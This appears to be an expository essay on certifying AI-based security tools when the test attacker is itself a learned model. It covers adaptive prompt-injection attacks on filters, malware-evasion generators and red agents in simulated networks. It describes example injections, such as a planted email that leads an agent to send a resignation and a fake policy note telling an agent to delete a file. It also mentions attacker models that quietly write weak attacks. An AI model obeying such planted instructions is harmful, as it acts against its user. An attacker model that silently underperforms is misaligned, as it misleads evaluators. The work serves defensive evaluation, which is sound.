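# Certifying AI-based security tools when the test attacker is itself an AI

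## Security tools, their tests and the problem of an AI attacker

In security certification, an independent body examines a product and formally states that it meets a set of written requirements. Buyers of smart cards, firewalls and operating systems have relied on certification for decades because few of them can test these products themselves. Many newer security products contain a trained model that decides what to block, flag or repair, and testers increasingly attack these products with trained models of their own. When such an attack fails, testers cannot tell from the result alone whether the product is strong or the attacker is weak.

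The *tool under test* is the AI-based product that a laboratory evaluates for the protection it provides. A *learned attacker* is a trained or model-driven program that generates attacks on that tool and uses feedback or further training to improve them.

### Four kinds of tool

A malware classifier takes in a file, or measurements computed from it, and outputs a score for how likely the file is to be malicious. A miss is a malicious file that scores below the blocking threshold. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) assembled a public collection of 3.2 million files for training and testing such classifiers.

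An intrusion detector analyzes records of activity on a network or computer and issues alerts. A miss is an intrusion that triggers no alert. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes AI-based detectors as learning a statistical model of normal activity and flagging departures from it. An intruder who behaves much like an ordinary user therefore has a fair chance of going undetected.

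A prompt-injection filter protects a language-model agent, meaning a program that reads emails, web pages and files and acts on a user's behalf. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in such material to redirect the agent. The filter takes in the text and puts out a verdict of safe or unsafe, and a miss is a hidden instruction that reaches the agent with a "safe" verdict. (A narrower count includes only the instructions that the agent goes on to obey.)

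An autonomous network defender observes the machines on a network and takes actions such as removing an intruder's process or restoring a machine from a clean image. A miss is a compromised machine that it leaves under the intruder's control. Most of these defenders learn by trial and reward in simulated networks, especially those of the CAGE Challenges, a series of public competitions. *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (2025) describes how the defender in the second challenge receives an observation, chooses an action and collects a reward at each step. Rice, Park and Kwasinski write in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) that they know of no defender in production whose responses come from this kind of training. The evidence on autonomous network defenders therefore comes almost entirely from simulators and small testbeds.

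All four tools can also produce false positives, where they treat legitimate activity as an attack. A miss rate means little without the false positive rate, since a filter that blocks everything misses no attacks. The baseline classifier of Joyce and colleagues caught 94.48 per cent of the malicious files in their test set, at a threshold where 1 per cent of clean files raised an alarm. A company that scans 100,000 clean files a day would get 1,000 false alarms a day at that threshold. Joyce and colleagues note that many detection tasks need a false positive rate below 0.1 per cent.

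False positive rates vary widely among prompt-injection filters. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compares detectors on harmless text of the kind that software tools return to AI agents, taken partly from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks. One detector flagged none of it, while another, ProtectAI v2, flagged 30.1 per cent of the outputs. Because one task can draw on several outputs, ProtectAI v2 would have stopped 69.1 per cent of the tasks. It flagged only 0.5 per cent of ordinary web pages, so testing it on web pages alone would have greatly understated its false positive rate on tool outputs. Harmless text is also far more common than injections in real use, which is why one study cited in *PIDS-Bench* (2026) treats a very low false positive rate as a primary requirement for any deployed filter.

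For an autonomous defender, a false positive is an unnecessary repair. Restoring a healthy machine interrupts whoever was working on it, and the simulator in CAGE Challenge 4 deducts a point for every restore order. Rice and colleagues ran KEEP, one of the two reference defenders in the field, and found that these deductions made up 41.4 per cent of the points it lost. By KEEP's own criterion, only 45.6 per cent of its restores were correct.

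### Who certifies, and what the certificate covers

The Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, provides an established model of who does what. According to CC Users Forum's *What is the CC evaluation process?*, the vendor engages an accredited laboratory and gives it the product and supporting evidence. The laboratory evaluates the product and reports to a certification body, which oversees the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. The vendor can fix problems during the evaluation. *Terms and Definitions*, the glossary of the certification body TrustCB, calls the party that pays the "sponsor". The sponsor is normally the vendor, and also acquires the right to use the certificate.

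The buyer is not a party to this contract, although the Common Criteria describes the needs of buyers, whom it calls risk owners, as the fundamental purpose of evaluation. Buyers of AI-based tools have little besides evaluation to rely on. In Computer Weekly's *Confidence in AI-powered cyber must be earned, not assumed*, Haris Pylarinos describes security managers as facing "a flood of claims" about what each product can detect or prevent. Pylarinos founded the security-training company Hack The Box and has an interest in more testing, but the description of the buyer's position seems fair.

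The laboratory checks a security claim, which states what the product protects, against whom and under which conditions. The last two parts are the threat model. In a Common Criteria evaluation, the vendor writes the claim in a document called the Security Target. The claim is based on a description of the threats to counter, the policies to enforce and the assumptions about the surroundings in which the product will run. A usable claim for a prompt-injection filter might assume an outsider who can send emails to the user, can see only whether the agent reacted, and has 10,000 attempts. It would then state that, against that outsider, no more than one hidden instruction in a thousand gets through and the filter blocks fewer than one legitimate email in a thousand.

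Small changes in such a sentence alter the test a great deal. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a large study of defences for language models, separates three levels of attacker knowledge: the attacker may have the whole model, including its internal parameters; may send inputs and see the model's numerical scores; or may see only the final output. This knowledge, together with queries, time and computing power, makes up the attack budget. The threat model also determines which weaknesses count. The Common Criteria classes a vulnerability as "residual" if only an attacker with greater means than the claim anticipates could use it. The standard has a scoring scheme for those means, and a product can pass with residual vulnerabilities. The standard's drafters warn that an evaluation has meaning only in the context of the properties evaluated and the methods used.

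Certifying a product is separate from qualifying the instrument that tests it. Qualification is evidence that a tool or test instrument is fit for a stated use. A laboratory that certifies the weight of goods needs a scale that somebody has checked, but checking the scale does not certify the goods. TrustCB requires its laboratories to hold accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, or an equivalent. That accreditation does not settle whether a particular trained attacker is effective against a particular kind of filter. The distinction is easy to miss now that, as Ghanem observes, the testing tools have become the same kind of system as the systems they test.

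### Fixed lists and learned attackers

The traditional way to test a security tool is with a static test set, a fixed list of attacks that someone prepared before seeing the tool. This is cheap and repeatable, and two products that face the same list get comparable scores. But the scores depend heavily on which attacks are in the list. Joyce and colleagues set aside 6,315 malicious files that none of roughly 70 antivirus products had recognised at first. Their reported results imply that a classifier scoring a random malicious file and a random clean file would rate the clean one as more suspicious about 3 times in 1,000 on the ordinary test set, and about 46 times in 1,000 when the malicious file came from the evasive set.

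A fixed list of attacks also cannot keep up with attackers who change their methods. An adaptive attack is one designed or tuned against a particular defence, and Nasr and colleagues used such attacks on 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (users' own attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions). For most of the 12, the reported attack success rate had been near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Static attacks in AgentDojo had succeeded 2 per cent of the time against one defence, MetaSecAlign; an automated search, in which a language model kept rewriting the attack text, raised that to 96 per cent on the same benchmark. The rates are not comparable between defences, because the team followed each defence's original test procedure, but this does not easily explain the increase within a single defence.

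Human experts can also produce adaptive attacks, but they are expensive and scarce. Laboratories want learned attackers first because a program can make attempts around the clock for as long as somebody pays for the computing. The second reason is novelty. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) says that fixed suites are useful for comparison, but that an automated attacker should also discover failures nobody had listed. The third reason is that a learned attacker can adapt to the defence and to each new version of it.

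OpenAI gives all three reasons in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which describes an attacker it trained against its own browser agent. The attacker proposes a hidden instruction, a simulator returns a full record of how the agent would reason and act in response, and the attacker revises the instruction several times before settling on a final version. In one attack it found, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but an email planted in the inbox led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI reports that the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human testing campaign or in outside reports. The post gives no success rates, so an outsider cannot judge how often the attacker found something new.

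Autonomous defenders have had the least exposure of this kind. *Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have evaluated them almost exclusively against scripted attackers with fixed behaviour. The team trained a fairly small language model to write attack strategies, which a second model turned into runnable code. Four CAGE 4 defenders scored on average 628 per cent worse against these attacks than against the stock script.

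### A lower bound and no upper bound

Learned attackers are stronger instruments than fixed lists, then, but they leave one limit of testing where it was. Write *A* for the set of all attackers that the threat model permits. Write *s*(*a*, *T*) for the attack success rate of attacker *a* against tool *T*, the share of its attempts that achieve the defined harmful outcome. What the buyer would like to know is the worst case *V*(*T*), the highest success rate that any attacker in *A* can reach. No laboratory can compute it, because *A* is far too large to search. The laboratory runs one attacker, *a*₀, and measures that attacker's rate. Since *a*₀ is itself a member of *A*,

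*V*(*T*) = sup { *s*(*a*, *T*) : *a* ∈ *A* } ≥ *s*(*a*₀, *T*),

where "sup" stands for the least upper bound, in effect the maximum. The test bounds the tool's vulnerability from below. If *a*₀ succeeds in 30 per cent of its attempts, the tool is at least that vulnerable, whatever anyone thinks of the attacker. If *a*₀ never succeeds, the inequality shrinks to *V*(*T*) ≥ 0, which everybody knew before the test began. From above, the only bound that comes for free is 100 per cent.

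Two prompt-injection filters can each block all 1,000 attempts by the same attacker and still differ widely against other attacks. Suppose every attempt is a variation on an open command to ignore the user and do something else. The first filter blocks them because it recognises instructions to the agent however they are phrased, while the second recognises only the vocabulary of commands. The attacker never tries other types of message, such as a dry note explaining that, under a new company policy, staff must log every change to a calendar by deleting a certain file. This example is modelled on a message that Nasr and colleagues used successfully against a commercial detector. If the first filter stops 99 in 100 such notes and the second stops 10 in 100, the second filter's worst-case attack success rate is at least 90 per cent, even though both test reports record 0 successes in 1,000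 attempts.

Running the attacker for longer does not separate the two filters if it keeps writing the same kind of message. A thousand attempts without a success put a statistical upper bound on *s*(*a*₀, *T*), the success rate of that one attacker, but not on *V*(*T*). Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the same point about test inputs in general: zero failures on inputs drawn from one distribution place no upper bound on the failure rate under another, unless an assumption links the two. This can be proved with the example of a tool that fails only in a region of inputs that the test almost never visits and real attackers almost always visit.

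The inequality applies only if *a*₀ belongs to *A*. OpenAI's attacker saw reasoning records that the company withholds from outsiders. Giving it that access is a sensible way to find flaws early, but its successful attacks count against a claim about outside attackers only if an outsider could have found them within the permitted budget.

The inequality is old and elementary. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) set it out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* for image classifiers, where an attacker alters pixels slightly to cause a wrong label. They called the gap between the true worst case and the measured one the model's "obscurity" to that attacker, and warned that high scores may reflect "strong defenses or weak attacks". On one standard image collection, a defence named PixelDefend had kept 75 per cent accuracy under the attack in its original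 evaluation, while a rival method, adversarial training, had kept 47 per cent. Under stronger attacks PixelDefend fell below 10 per cent and adversarial training stayed just under 47, so a buyer relying on the original scores would have chosen the weaker defence.

An attack success rate depends on both the tool and the attacker, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when such a rate can count as a measurement of the system's safety at all. Rice and colleagues show this dependence with an attacker that did not learn. They adjusted the stock CAGE 4 attacker by hand so that it took full control of a machine faster, spent less time exploring once it had that control and returned more often to machines it already held. KEEP's average score fell from −187 to −1,116, even though the defender had not changed.

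Nasr and colleagues also measured part of what a strong automated attacker misses. Alongside their automated attacks, they ran an online competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the humans collectively succeeded 100 per cent of the time. A laboratory using only the automated search would have counted the remaining 31 per cent as successful defences.

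## How learned attackers are built and where they stop searching

Learned attackers that edit malware, write hostile emails or break into simulated networks all run much the same loop. Before the first attempt, their builders make a few choices that largely determine which attacks the program will never try. A laboratory that knows these choices can therefore identify some of what an unsuccessful attack run has missed.

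### The attacker loop

The builders first list the actions the attacker may take, such as appending data to a file, writing text into the body of an email or scanning part of a network. They then write an objective, a rule that turns the outcome of an attempt into a number. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, this number is called the reward. The builders also decide how much of the target the attacker can see and set the attack budget.

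The attacker then produces a candidate attack. A validity check tests whether the threat model allows it. For example, modified malware must still work, and an outsider's text must arrive through a channel that outsiders can reach. A grader determines whether the candidate caused the defined harm, and the attacker uses the result to update itself or its stock of candidates before trying again. Nasr and colleagues describe nearly the same cycle as "propose, score, select, update", and apply it to human attackers too.

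For example, their search attack on language-model agents keeps a pool of hostile texts for each scenario. A language model reads some of these texts, with their scores and the agent's responses, and writes eight new ones. The software plants each new text in the agent's data and runs the agent. Another language model then scores each text from 1 to 10, and the promising ones go into the pool. The search stops after 800 queries if it has not succeeded.

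Learned attackers are trained on graded scores because a yes-or-no result does not distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Nasr and colleagues note that the search is essentially random when it has only yes-or-no results. But a graded score only approximates success. When the team trained an attacker against StruQ, a defence that fine-tunes the model on examples of attacks, the attacker learned to repeat the target phrase many times. Language models tend to echo repeated text, so the score rose without revealing much about the defence. The team checked all its attacks by hand to rule out successes of this kind.

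Many recent attackers update themselves with an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The attacker writes a group of *G* candidates for the same task, candidate *i* earns a reward *r*ᵢ, and the algorithm compares each reward with the group's average:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*₁, …, *r*_G)) / sd(*r*₁, …, *r*_G),

where sd is the standard deviation. Training makes candidates with a positive *A* more likely and candidates with a negative *A* less likely. Suppose that the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and that an untrained attacker succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. All candidates in a group of eight then fail with probability 0.999⁸, or about 99.2 per cent. Every reward in such a group equals the average, so the attacker learns nothing from it. Against a strong filter, an attacker can finish its training almost as weak as it began. *PISmith* (2026), which trains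 an attacker with a yes-or-no reward and no view inside the target, includes an analysis of the limits of standard GRPO for this task.

Once the attacker starts to succeed, the difficulty is different. Training maximizes the expected reward

*J*(π) = Σₓ π(*x*) *r*(*x*),

where π(*x*) is the probability that the attacker writes text *x*. An attacker that always writes the same successful text reaches *J* = 1, the maximum, and an attacker with a hundred different successful texts does no better. Training therefore tends to concentrate the attacker on whatever worked first, which is known as collapse. The success rate can approach 100 per cent when the test has exercised a single weakness. This does little harm to the first verdict, since the tool has failed anyway. It matters much more at the retest: if the vendor blocks that one pattern, a collapsed attacker has little else to try, and the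 repaired tool may pass.

Builders have partial remedies. The search attack of Nasr and colleagues sorts its pool of texts into cells by length and diversity and keeps the best text in each cell, so one strong pattern cannot displace all the others. *Heads of Security* (2026) trains each attacker against a main target and an easier second target. The easier target presumably provides the early successes that GRPO needs, though the attacker may also learn patterns that work only on that target.

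### Malware that still has to run

To evade a malware classifier, an attacker changes a malicious file until the classifier labels it clean. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) writes the changed file as *X*′ = *G*(*X*), where *X* is the original file and the generator *G* must preserve what the malware does. The list of permitted actions depends mainly on this requirement.

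*Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes three such generators. AMG uses reinforcement learning to choose among modifications that leave the program's function intact. GAMMA uses a genetic algorithm to insert content from clean files, either at the end of the malware or in new sections. MAB-Malware treats the choice of modifications as a multi-armed bandit problem, learning by trial and error which ones work. It modifies a file until the file evades the classifier and aims to change as little as possible. Neither goal requires it to find a second, different way to evade the classifier.

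Many methods in this family only add material, because removing existing features may break the program, as *Learning to Look Benign* (2026) explains. This is sensible for a tool that edits finished files, but a malware author who has the source code can rewrite and recompile the whole program. A classifier that withstands every inserted section and appended byte may still miss the rewritten version.

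Even within the editing approach, an attacker's success depends heavily on its list of actions. *Adversarial Malware Generation in Linux ELF Binaries via Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) describes a generator for Linux programs with 12 types of modification and seven sources of data to insert. With everything enabled, 67.74 per cent of the modified files evaded the classifier. Ten other configurations had evasion rates from 0 to 67.74 per cent, with four below 4 per cent. A laboratory that used one of those four would have reported a nearly perfect classifier. One of the ten matched the full set exactly, so a shorter list does not always weaken the attacker. It is hard to tell in advance which actions a given classifier is weak against.

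An attacker that can see inside the classifier can calculate which changes lower the score fastest, while one without that access has to find them by trial and error. According to *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, trial-and-error attackers are typically slower and may succeed less often, but their attacks may carry over better to other classifiers. A laboratory testing one product would therefore benefit from using inside access where the vendor can provide it.

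The validity check can be too lax or too strict. Some attackers change only the numerical description of a file that the classifier receives, and it may be impossible to build a working program that matches the new numbers. Counting such a case as a success overstates the tool's weakness. *PhantomCall* (2026) examines whether its modified files still behave like the originals as a separate research question from whether they evade detection. A check that is too strict discards attacks that would have worked, which understates the tool's weakness.

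The attackers' objective also limits what they search for. *Learning to Look Benign* observes that existing attackers count any verdict other than "malware" as success, whichever kind of harmless program the file comes to resemble. Their objective doesn't reward imitating a particular kind, such as an accounting package, which might matter in a company that inspects unfamiliar software more closely. *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection* (Acharya and Zhang, 2026) argues that most attackers aim for a wrong verdict and a file that runs, and overlook monitoring for drift, meaning gradual changes in the data a classifier sees. An attack that evades the classifier may still set off the drift monitor, so results from such attackers can make a product with good monitoring look worse than it is.

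All these generators edit files, but some products classify a program by what it does when it runs. *A Practical Adversarial Attack against Sequence-based Deep Learning Malware Classifiers* (2025) uses reinforcement learning against such detectors and reports outperforming earlier attacks on several of them. Testing a product that combines both kinds of detection requires both kinds of attacker, and probably one that can change the file and its behaviour together.

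### Language models that write injections

Attackers on prompt-injection filters could write any text, but in practice their builders narrow the options considerably.

*Heads of Security* and *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) both use RL-Hammer, a published method in which a fairly small language model learns to write injections through GRPO. The training cases come from InjecAgent, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* uses 510 cases, which pair 17 user tasks with 30 attacker instructions. It splits them at random into 310 for training, 100 for validation and 100 for the final test. Each instruction appears in 17 cases, so almost certainly all 30 are in the training set. The final test therefore measures how well the attacker handles new pairings of familiar tasks and instructions, and provides little evidence about harmful goals outside the 30.

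*Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* trains a new attacker for each model under test and reports the success rate at successive stages of training. These rates are more useful than a single final number because a rate still rising when training ends is a sign that the budget cut the search short. *Heads of Security* tries attackers trained on different targets against the same model and reports the highest average success rate among them. The highest result is the one to use because any valid attack sets a lower bound on the tool's vulnerability.

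The starting material also narrows the search. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trains an attacker to write suffixes, text that hijacks the target model when added to its input. Each prompt to the attacker contains four examples from a pool of 16 handwritten attacks. When a training case comes up again, the prompt also contains the best suffix so far for the attacker to improve on. These examples and earlier suffixes help the attacker get started, but they probably also make its new suffixes resemble them. In the final test, the attacker writes eight suffixes for each of 108 new cases, and many of these 864 suffixes may well be variations on the same few ideas.

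*GPT-Red* (2026) broadens the search by training an attacker and a defender against each other, with rewards that depend on which of them succeeded, so the attacker's target keeps changing. The attacker may edit only the part of the input that the threat model allows, and programs check the outcome. GPT-Red's direct injections also cover a wider mix of instructions, target behaviours and languages than earlier collections. Some of its environments allow attacks through images, which can expose weaknesses in how an agent reads pictures that a text-only attacker would never find.

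Most learned attackers train in episodes that end with the current task, so however long they train, they cannot discover attacks that build up over several sessions. For example, an attack might plant a false entry in an agent's long-term memory that does its damage weeks later. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) classifies 116 papers by the part of the agent under attack and by how long the attack takes to unfold. None of the benchmarks in the survey tests attacks that span several sessions. Chu classified the papers alone, so the exact counts may be slightly off, but coding errors are unlikely to explain a complete absence. The survey also cites an attack on agent memory that succeeded in planting its entries in 98.2 per cent of attempts.

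The attacker model may also refuse to attack. Developers train most commercial language models to turn down harmful requests, and a request to write a prompt injection can look like one. If the model declines, or writes a mild attack without saying so, a careless laboratory may record a failed attack, which makes the tool appear stronger than it is. Published figures on how often this happens are scarce, and the clearest evidence is indirect. For their reinforcement-learning experiments, Nasr and colleagues chose a closed-source base model with no safety alignment. Other teams start from models that have had some safety training, such as the Llama model in *Heads of Security*. Further training with a reward for successful attacks may well stop the refusals, but they could persist for particular subjects, which would then go untested. A laboratory can guard against this fairly easily by recording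 refusals separately from failed attacks and checking which goals they cluster around.

### Twelve defences before and after adaptation

The best evidence that these gaps matter comes from tests that repeat an earlier evaluation with a stronger attacker. Nasr and colleagues ran such tests on 12 defences. Seven of these add protection around an existing model and were tested on AgentDojo. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special delimiters, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Protect AI, PIGuard, PromptGuard and Model Armor are detectors that classify text as safe or unsafe. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again.

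The table shows attack success rates for two of the models the team placed behind these defences. "Static" is AgentDojo's fixed attack template, and "search" is the adaptive search attack.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
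| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Static attacks had a 0 per cent success rate against GPT-5 Mini with every defence tested and with none. A vendor could have put any filter in front of that model, even one that did nothing, and reported that no attack got through. The search attack succeeded in 75 per cent of scenarios, both with no defence and with PromptGuard.

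PIGuard held up best with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the agent completed only 39 per cent of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74 per cent without a defence. Some of the apparent resistance may come from how much the filter blocks, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would last if the filter were tuned to an acceptable false positive rate.

The other five defences did no better. The search attack succeeded almost every time against MetaSecAlign, a model fine-tuned to resist injections. The team tested the remaining four with an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. It succeeded in every case against StruQ and against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, and in 98 per cent of cases against RPO, which adds an optimized protective prompt. The fourth, Data Sentinel, hides a secret key in a test prompt and treats a text as hostile if the model fails to repeat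 the key. Its designers had reported almost no missed attacks. The trained attacker redirected the model to a different task, which the model then performed with more than 80 per cent accuracy, about as well as an undefended model.

In training against Data Sentinel, the attacker began with simple prompts, all of which failed. Midway through, it found a few texts that partly worked and quickly refined them into a precise attack. A laboratory that stopped in the first phase would have recorded a clean pass and seen no sign in the scores that a breakthrough was near. Against other defences the scores rose smoothly, so a laboratory that stopped early would have had at least some warning.

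In most scenarios, the search attack stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries, so more queries in the same run would probably have helped little. Nasr and colleagues expect several independent runs to help more, since results varied widely between runs.

The comparison with people supports the same conclusion. Together, the human participants beat the search attack, but the combined count favours them because up to several hundred people might attempt a scenario that the search attempted once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios in the comparison, the best succeeded in 75 per cent and the other two did worse than the search, which succeeded in 69 per cent. The automated attacker was therefore roughly as good as one capable and persistent person, but it missed attacks that a varied crowd could find. Most human attempts failed, and against MELON no more than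 2.4 per cent of submissions succeeded on any model. The crowd's advantage seems to come from the variety of its ideas.

These results do not cover designs in which the agent plans all its actions before it reads any untrusted text. The team left them out because an injection cannot alter the plan, so the attack would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. Such designs suit fewer tasks, but for those tasks they may offer protection that does not depend on recognising hostile text.

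### Red agents in simulated networks

Researchers who train autonomous network defenders call the attacker a red agent and the defender a blue agent. The loop is the same as before, except that the builders also supply the simulated world where the attack takes place. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (Foley and Highnam, 2024) describes the simulator used in the first CAGE Challenge. The red agent starts with access to one user's machine. It can scan a subnet for machines, scan a machine's ports, exploit a service, raise its level of access, disrupt the operational server or wait. It cannot phish a second employee or use a stolen password, because the simulator has no such actions.

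Most of these red agents do not learn. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) explains that the organisers designed them for each scenario. One agent, B-line, has the layout of the network and heads almost directly for the operational server. Another, Meander, explores and spreads gradually. A third does nothing. According to *Beyond CAGE* (2022), a defender's score adds up its results against all three agents at three game lengths, so a third of the settings test only whether the defender leaves the network alone when nothing is attacking it.

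With so few attackers, a defender can learn their particular habits instead of learning to defend in general. A cross-test checks for this by testing a defender against a different red agent from the one it trained against. Foley and Highnam ran every pairing, both matched and crossed. In *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense*, Ramamurthy and Dhir (2025) ran only crossed pairings for their own defender. The closest matched scores therefore come from other defenders in the same paper, which use a standard algorithm and faced the same red agent in training and testing. In the table below, zero is the best possible score.

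| Defender | Score against B-line | Score against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Foley and Highnam, trained on B-line | −10.80 | −61.05 |
| Foley and Highnam, trained on Meander | −38.52 | −7.06 |
| Ramamurthy and Dhir, trained on B-line | – | −20.76 |
| Ramamurthy and Dhir, trained on Meander | −15.93 | – |
| Standard defenders, each trained on the red agent it faces | −13.23 | −16.28 |

The fair comparison is within each column, because the two red agents do different amounts of damage. In Foley and Highnam's results, the defender trained on B-line lost almost nine times as many points to Meander as the defender trained on Meander. Against B-line, the defender trained on Meander lost about three and a half times as many points as the one trained on B-line. The gaps in Ramamurthy and Dhir's results are only 2.70 and 4.48 points, well within the spread between episodes. Their defender represents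 the network as a graph and may have learned something more general, but this is a guess without matched scores for the same model. The two papers also use different versions of the challenge.

Foley and Highnam solved the problem for the competition, which they won. They trained a controller that identifies which red agent is attacking and selects the matching specialist, and this combination scored −11.01 against B-line and −5.84 against Meander. The solution is clever, but it also shows how testing against a small set of known attackers can reward the wrong skill. The controller had one specialist for each of the test's two active attackers, and how it would perform against a third is an open question.

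A weak red agent can also make a hard task look easy. Ramamurthy and Dhir enlarged the simulated network from 13 machines to 1,000 and ran Meander against one of their defenders. The defender's average score was −2.40, compared with −20.49 on the small network. The two scores may not be on quite the same scale, but the defender apparently did better because Meander failed to find its way through the larger network, not because that network is easier to defend. Ramamurthy and Dhir take the result as a sign of how difficult it is to design a good red agent for a large network.

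Learned red agents do better in some respects, but they can fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. Li, El Rami and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Autonomous Cyber Operation Agents*, trained one in a testbed that runs real attack tools on an emulated network. The agent chose among 16 techniques, lost 1 point for each action and gained 100 for reaching the server that controls the whole domain, which ended the episode. This reward favours the shortest route to a single target. An earlier version of the agent's input included irrelevant details, such as the order in which the agent had discovered the machines. When that order changed, or when a machine had an extra service, the agent failed. In many cases the route it had learned was still open, so a certifier who saw only the failure might have wrongly credited the defence.

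The attacker's goal matters as much as its route. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, added database, authentication and front-end servers to a CAGE network. A defender trained on the standard reward protected the operational server well. When the red agent attacked the new servers instead, it did about as much damage as it did against a defender that only watched. The team had deliberately left these servers out of the reward. The defender had faced attacks on them throughout its training, but that experience did not help because losing them did not lower its reward.

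Some successful attacks go unrecorded because of how the simulator calculates the score. *CybORG++* (2024) lists bugs in the simulator for the second CAGE Challenge, including one where the red agent was reliably rewarded for taking over a machine only if it used certain types of exploit. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, found a subtler problem. Simulators of this type let the two sides act in turn and calculate the score at the end of each step. If the red agent takes over a machine and the defender restores it within the same step, the score shows no compromise, although on a real network an intruder could copy a good deal of data in that time. In one of their examples, the attacker held three machines during the step and two at the end. They propose counting the larger number, which does not depend on who moves first.

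In *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop whose 25 participants recommend less predictable red agents that behave partly at random, switch strategies and, where feasible, train alongside the defender. They also warn that agents can learn to exploit artefacts of a simplified simulator. This applies to red agents too, and an attack that depends on a simulator bug would be as misleading as a defence that does.

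### Do adaptive tests give the attacker too much?

Makers of defences can reasonably reply to results like these that an adaptive test may give the attacker access and budgets that no real attacker has. Nasr and colleagues partly accept this. They deliberately assume large computing resources because they are more interested in whether a defence works at all than in how much effort it takes to break. They also gave their trained attacker the method section of each defence's paper, and their search attack on the detectors received the detector's confidence score, which an outsider might never see.

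The objection to the budget seems weak for the search attack. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 46, depending on the defence. The highest median across all models was 110. These medians leave out the scenarios in which the search failed, so they understate the typical effort somewhat. But a vendor whose claim allows an outsider thousands of attempts has little reason to object to an attack that needed 46. The objection is stronger for the reinforcement-learning attacks, which used a larger budget of 32 sessions of five attempts for each case.

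Knowing the defence's design helped the search attack, but the attack usually succeeded without it. Against MELON with a Llama model, it succeeded in 76 per cent of scenarios without being told how the defence works and in 95 per cent with full details. The human participants did not know which defences they faced, if any, but they could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls, which an outsider usually cannot.

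The objection to access is stronger, though how strong depends on the kind of feedback. The attacker in *Learning to Inject* (2026) learns from two signals: whether the agent carried out the planted instruction, and whether it also completed the user's original task. A real attacker can often observe the planted action, for instance when an email arrives. It is a stronger assumption that the attacker also knows whether the user's task succeeded. The paper describes this as realistic when attackers prepare their attack on a copy of the system that they control, or when the developer runs the test.

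The objection is weaker still when an attacker can prepare on a copy. Protect AI's detector and PromptGuard are publicly available, so an attacker can run them on their own hardware, read the confidence scores and make as many attempts as that hardware allows before sending any email. Limits on queries to the live product would not prevent this. For a proprietary product, the attacker would have to build an approximate copy, and an attack that works on the copy may fail on the product.

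The rest of the reply concerns the conditions of use. None of these tests included a security team that notices 40 strange emails and blocks the sender, and a vendor could fairly ask for credit for that protection. But the filter alone doesn't provide it, so the credit has to come from a test of the filter and the team together. OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", Fortune (2025) reports, so a realistic security claim will nearly always limit the attacker in some way. If an attack used more access or more queries than the claim allows, the laboratory should rerun it within those limits before counting it against the tool. If the restricted attack fails, the tool has withstood one more attempt, but from a weaker attacker than the original.

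## Estimating which attacks the test has missed

When the attacker stops finding anything new, the laboratory has to decide whether to end the test. It would help to know the test's coverage, which is the share of possible attacks that the test has tried. But nobody can list every possible attack on a malware classifier or a prompt-injection filter, so this share can't be calculated. The coverage measures in use all count something else, and each is useful only to the extent that what it counts corresponds to real attacks.

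### Catalogues of techniques

The simplest method is to count how many entries in a list of known techniques the test has tried. MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of methods that intruders have used against computer networks, and security teams often mark which entries a test has exercised. OWASP's *AI security testing*, a guide from a software security non-profit, recommends a similar approach for AI systems. Before the test, the testers decide which layers of the system they will attack, how thoroughly, and with how many test cases. For an AI agent, the layers are the language model's reasoning, the tools it calls, the infrastructure, and the messages between agents. Afterwards, they report each category they left out as a separate finding.

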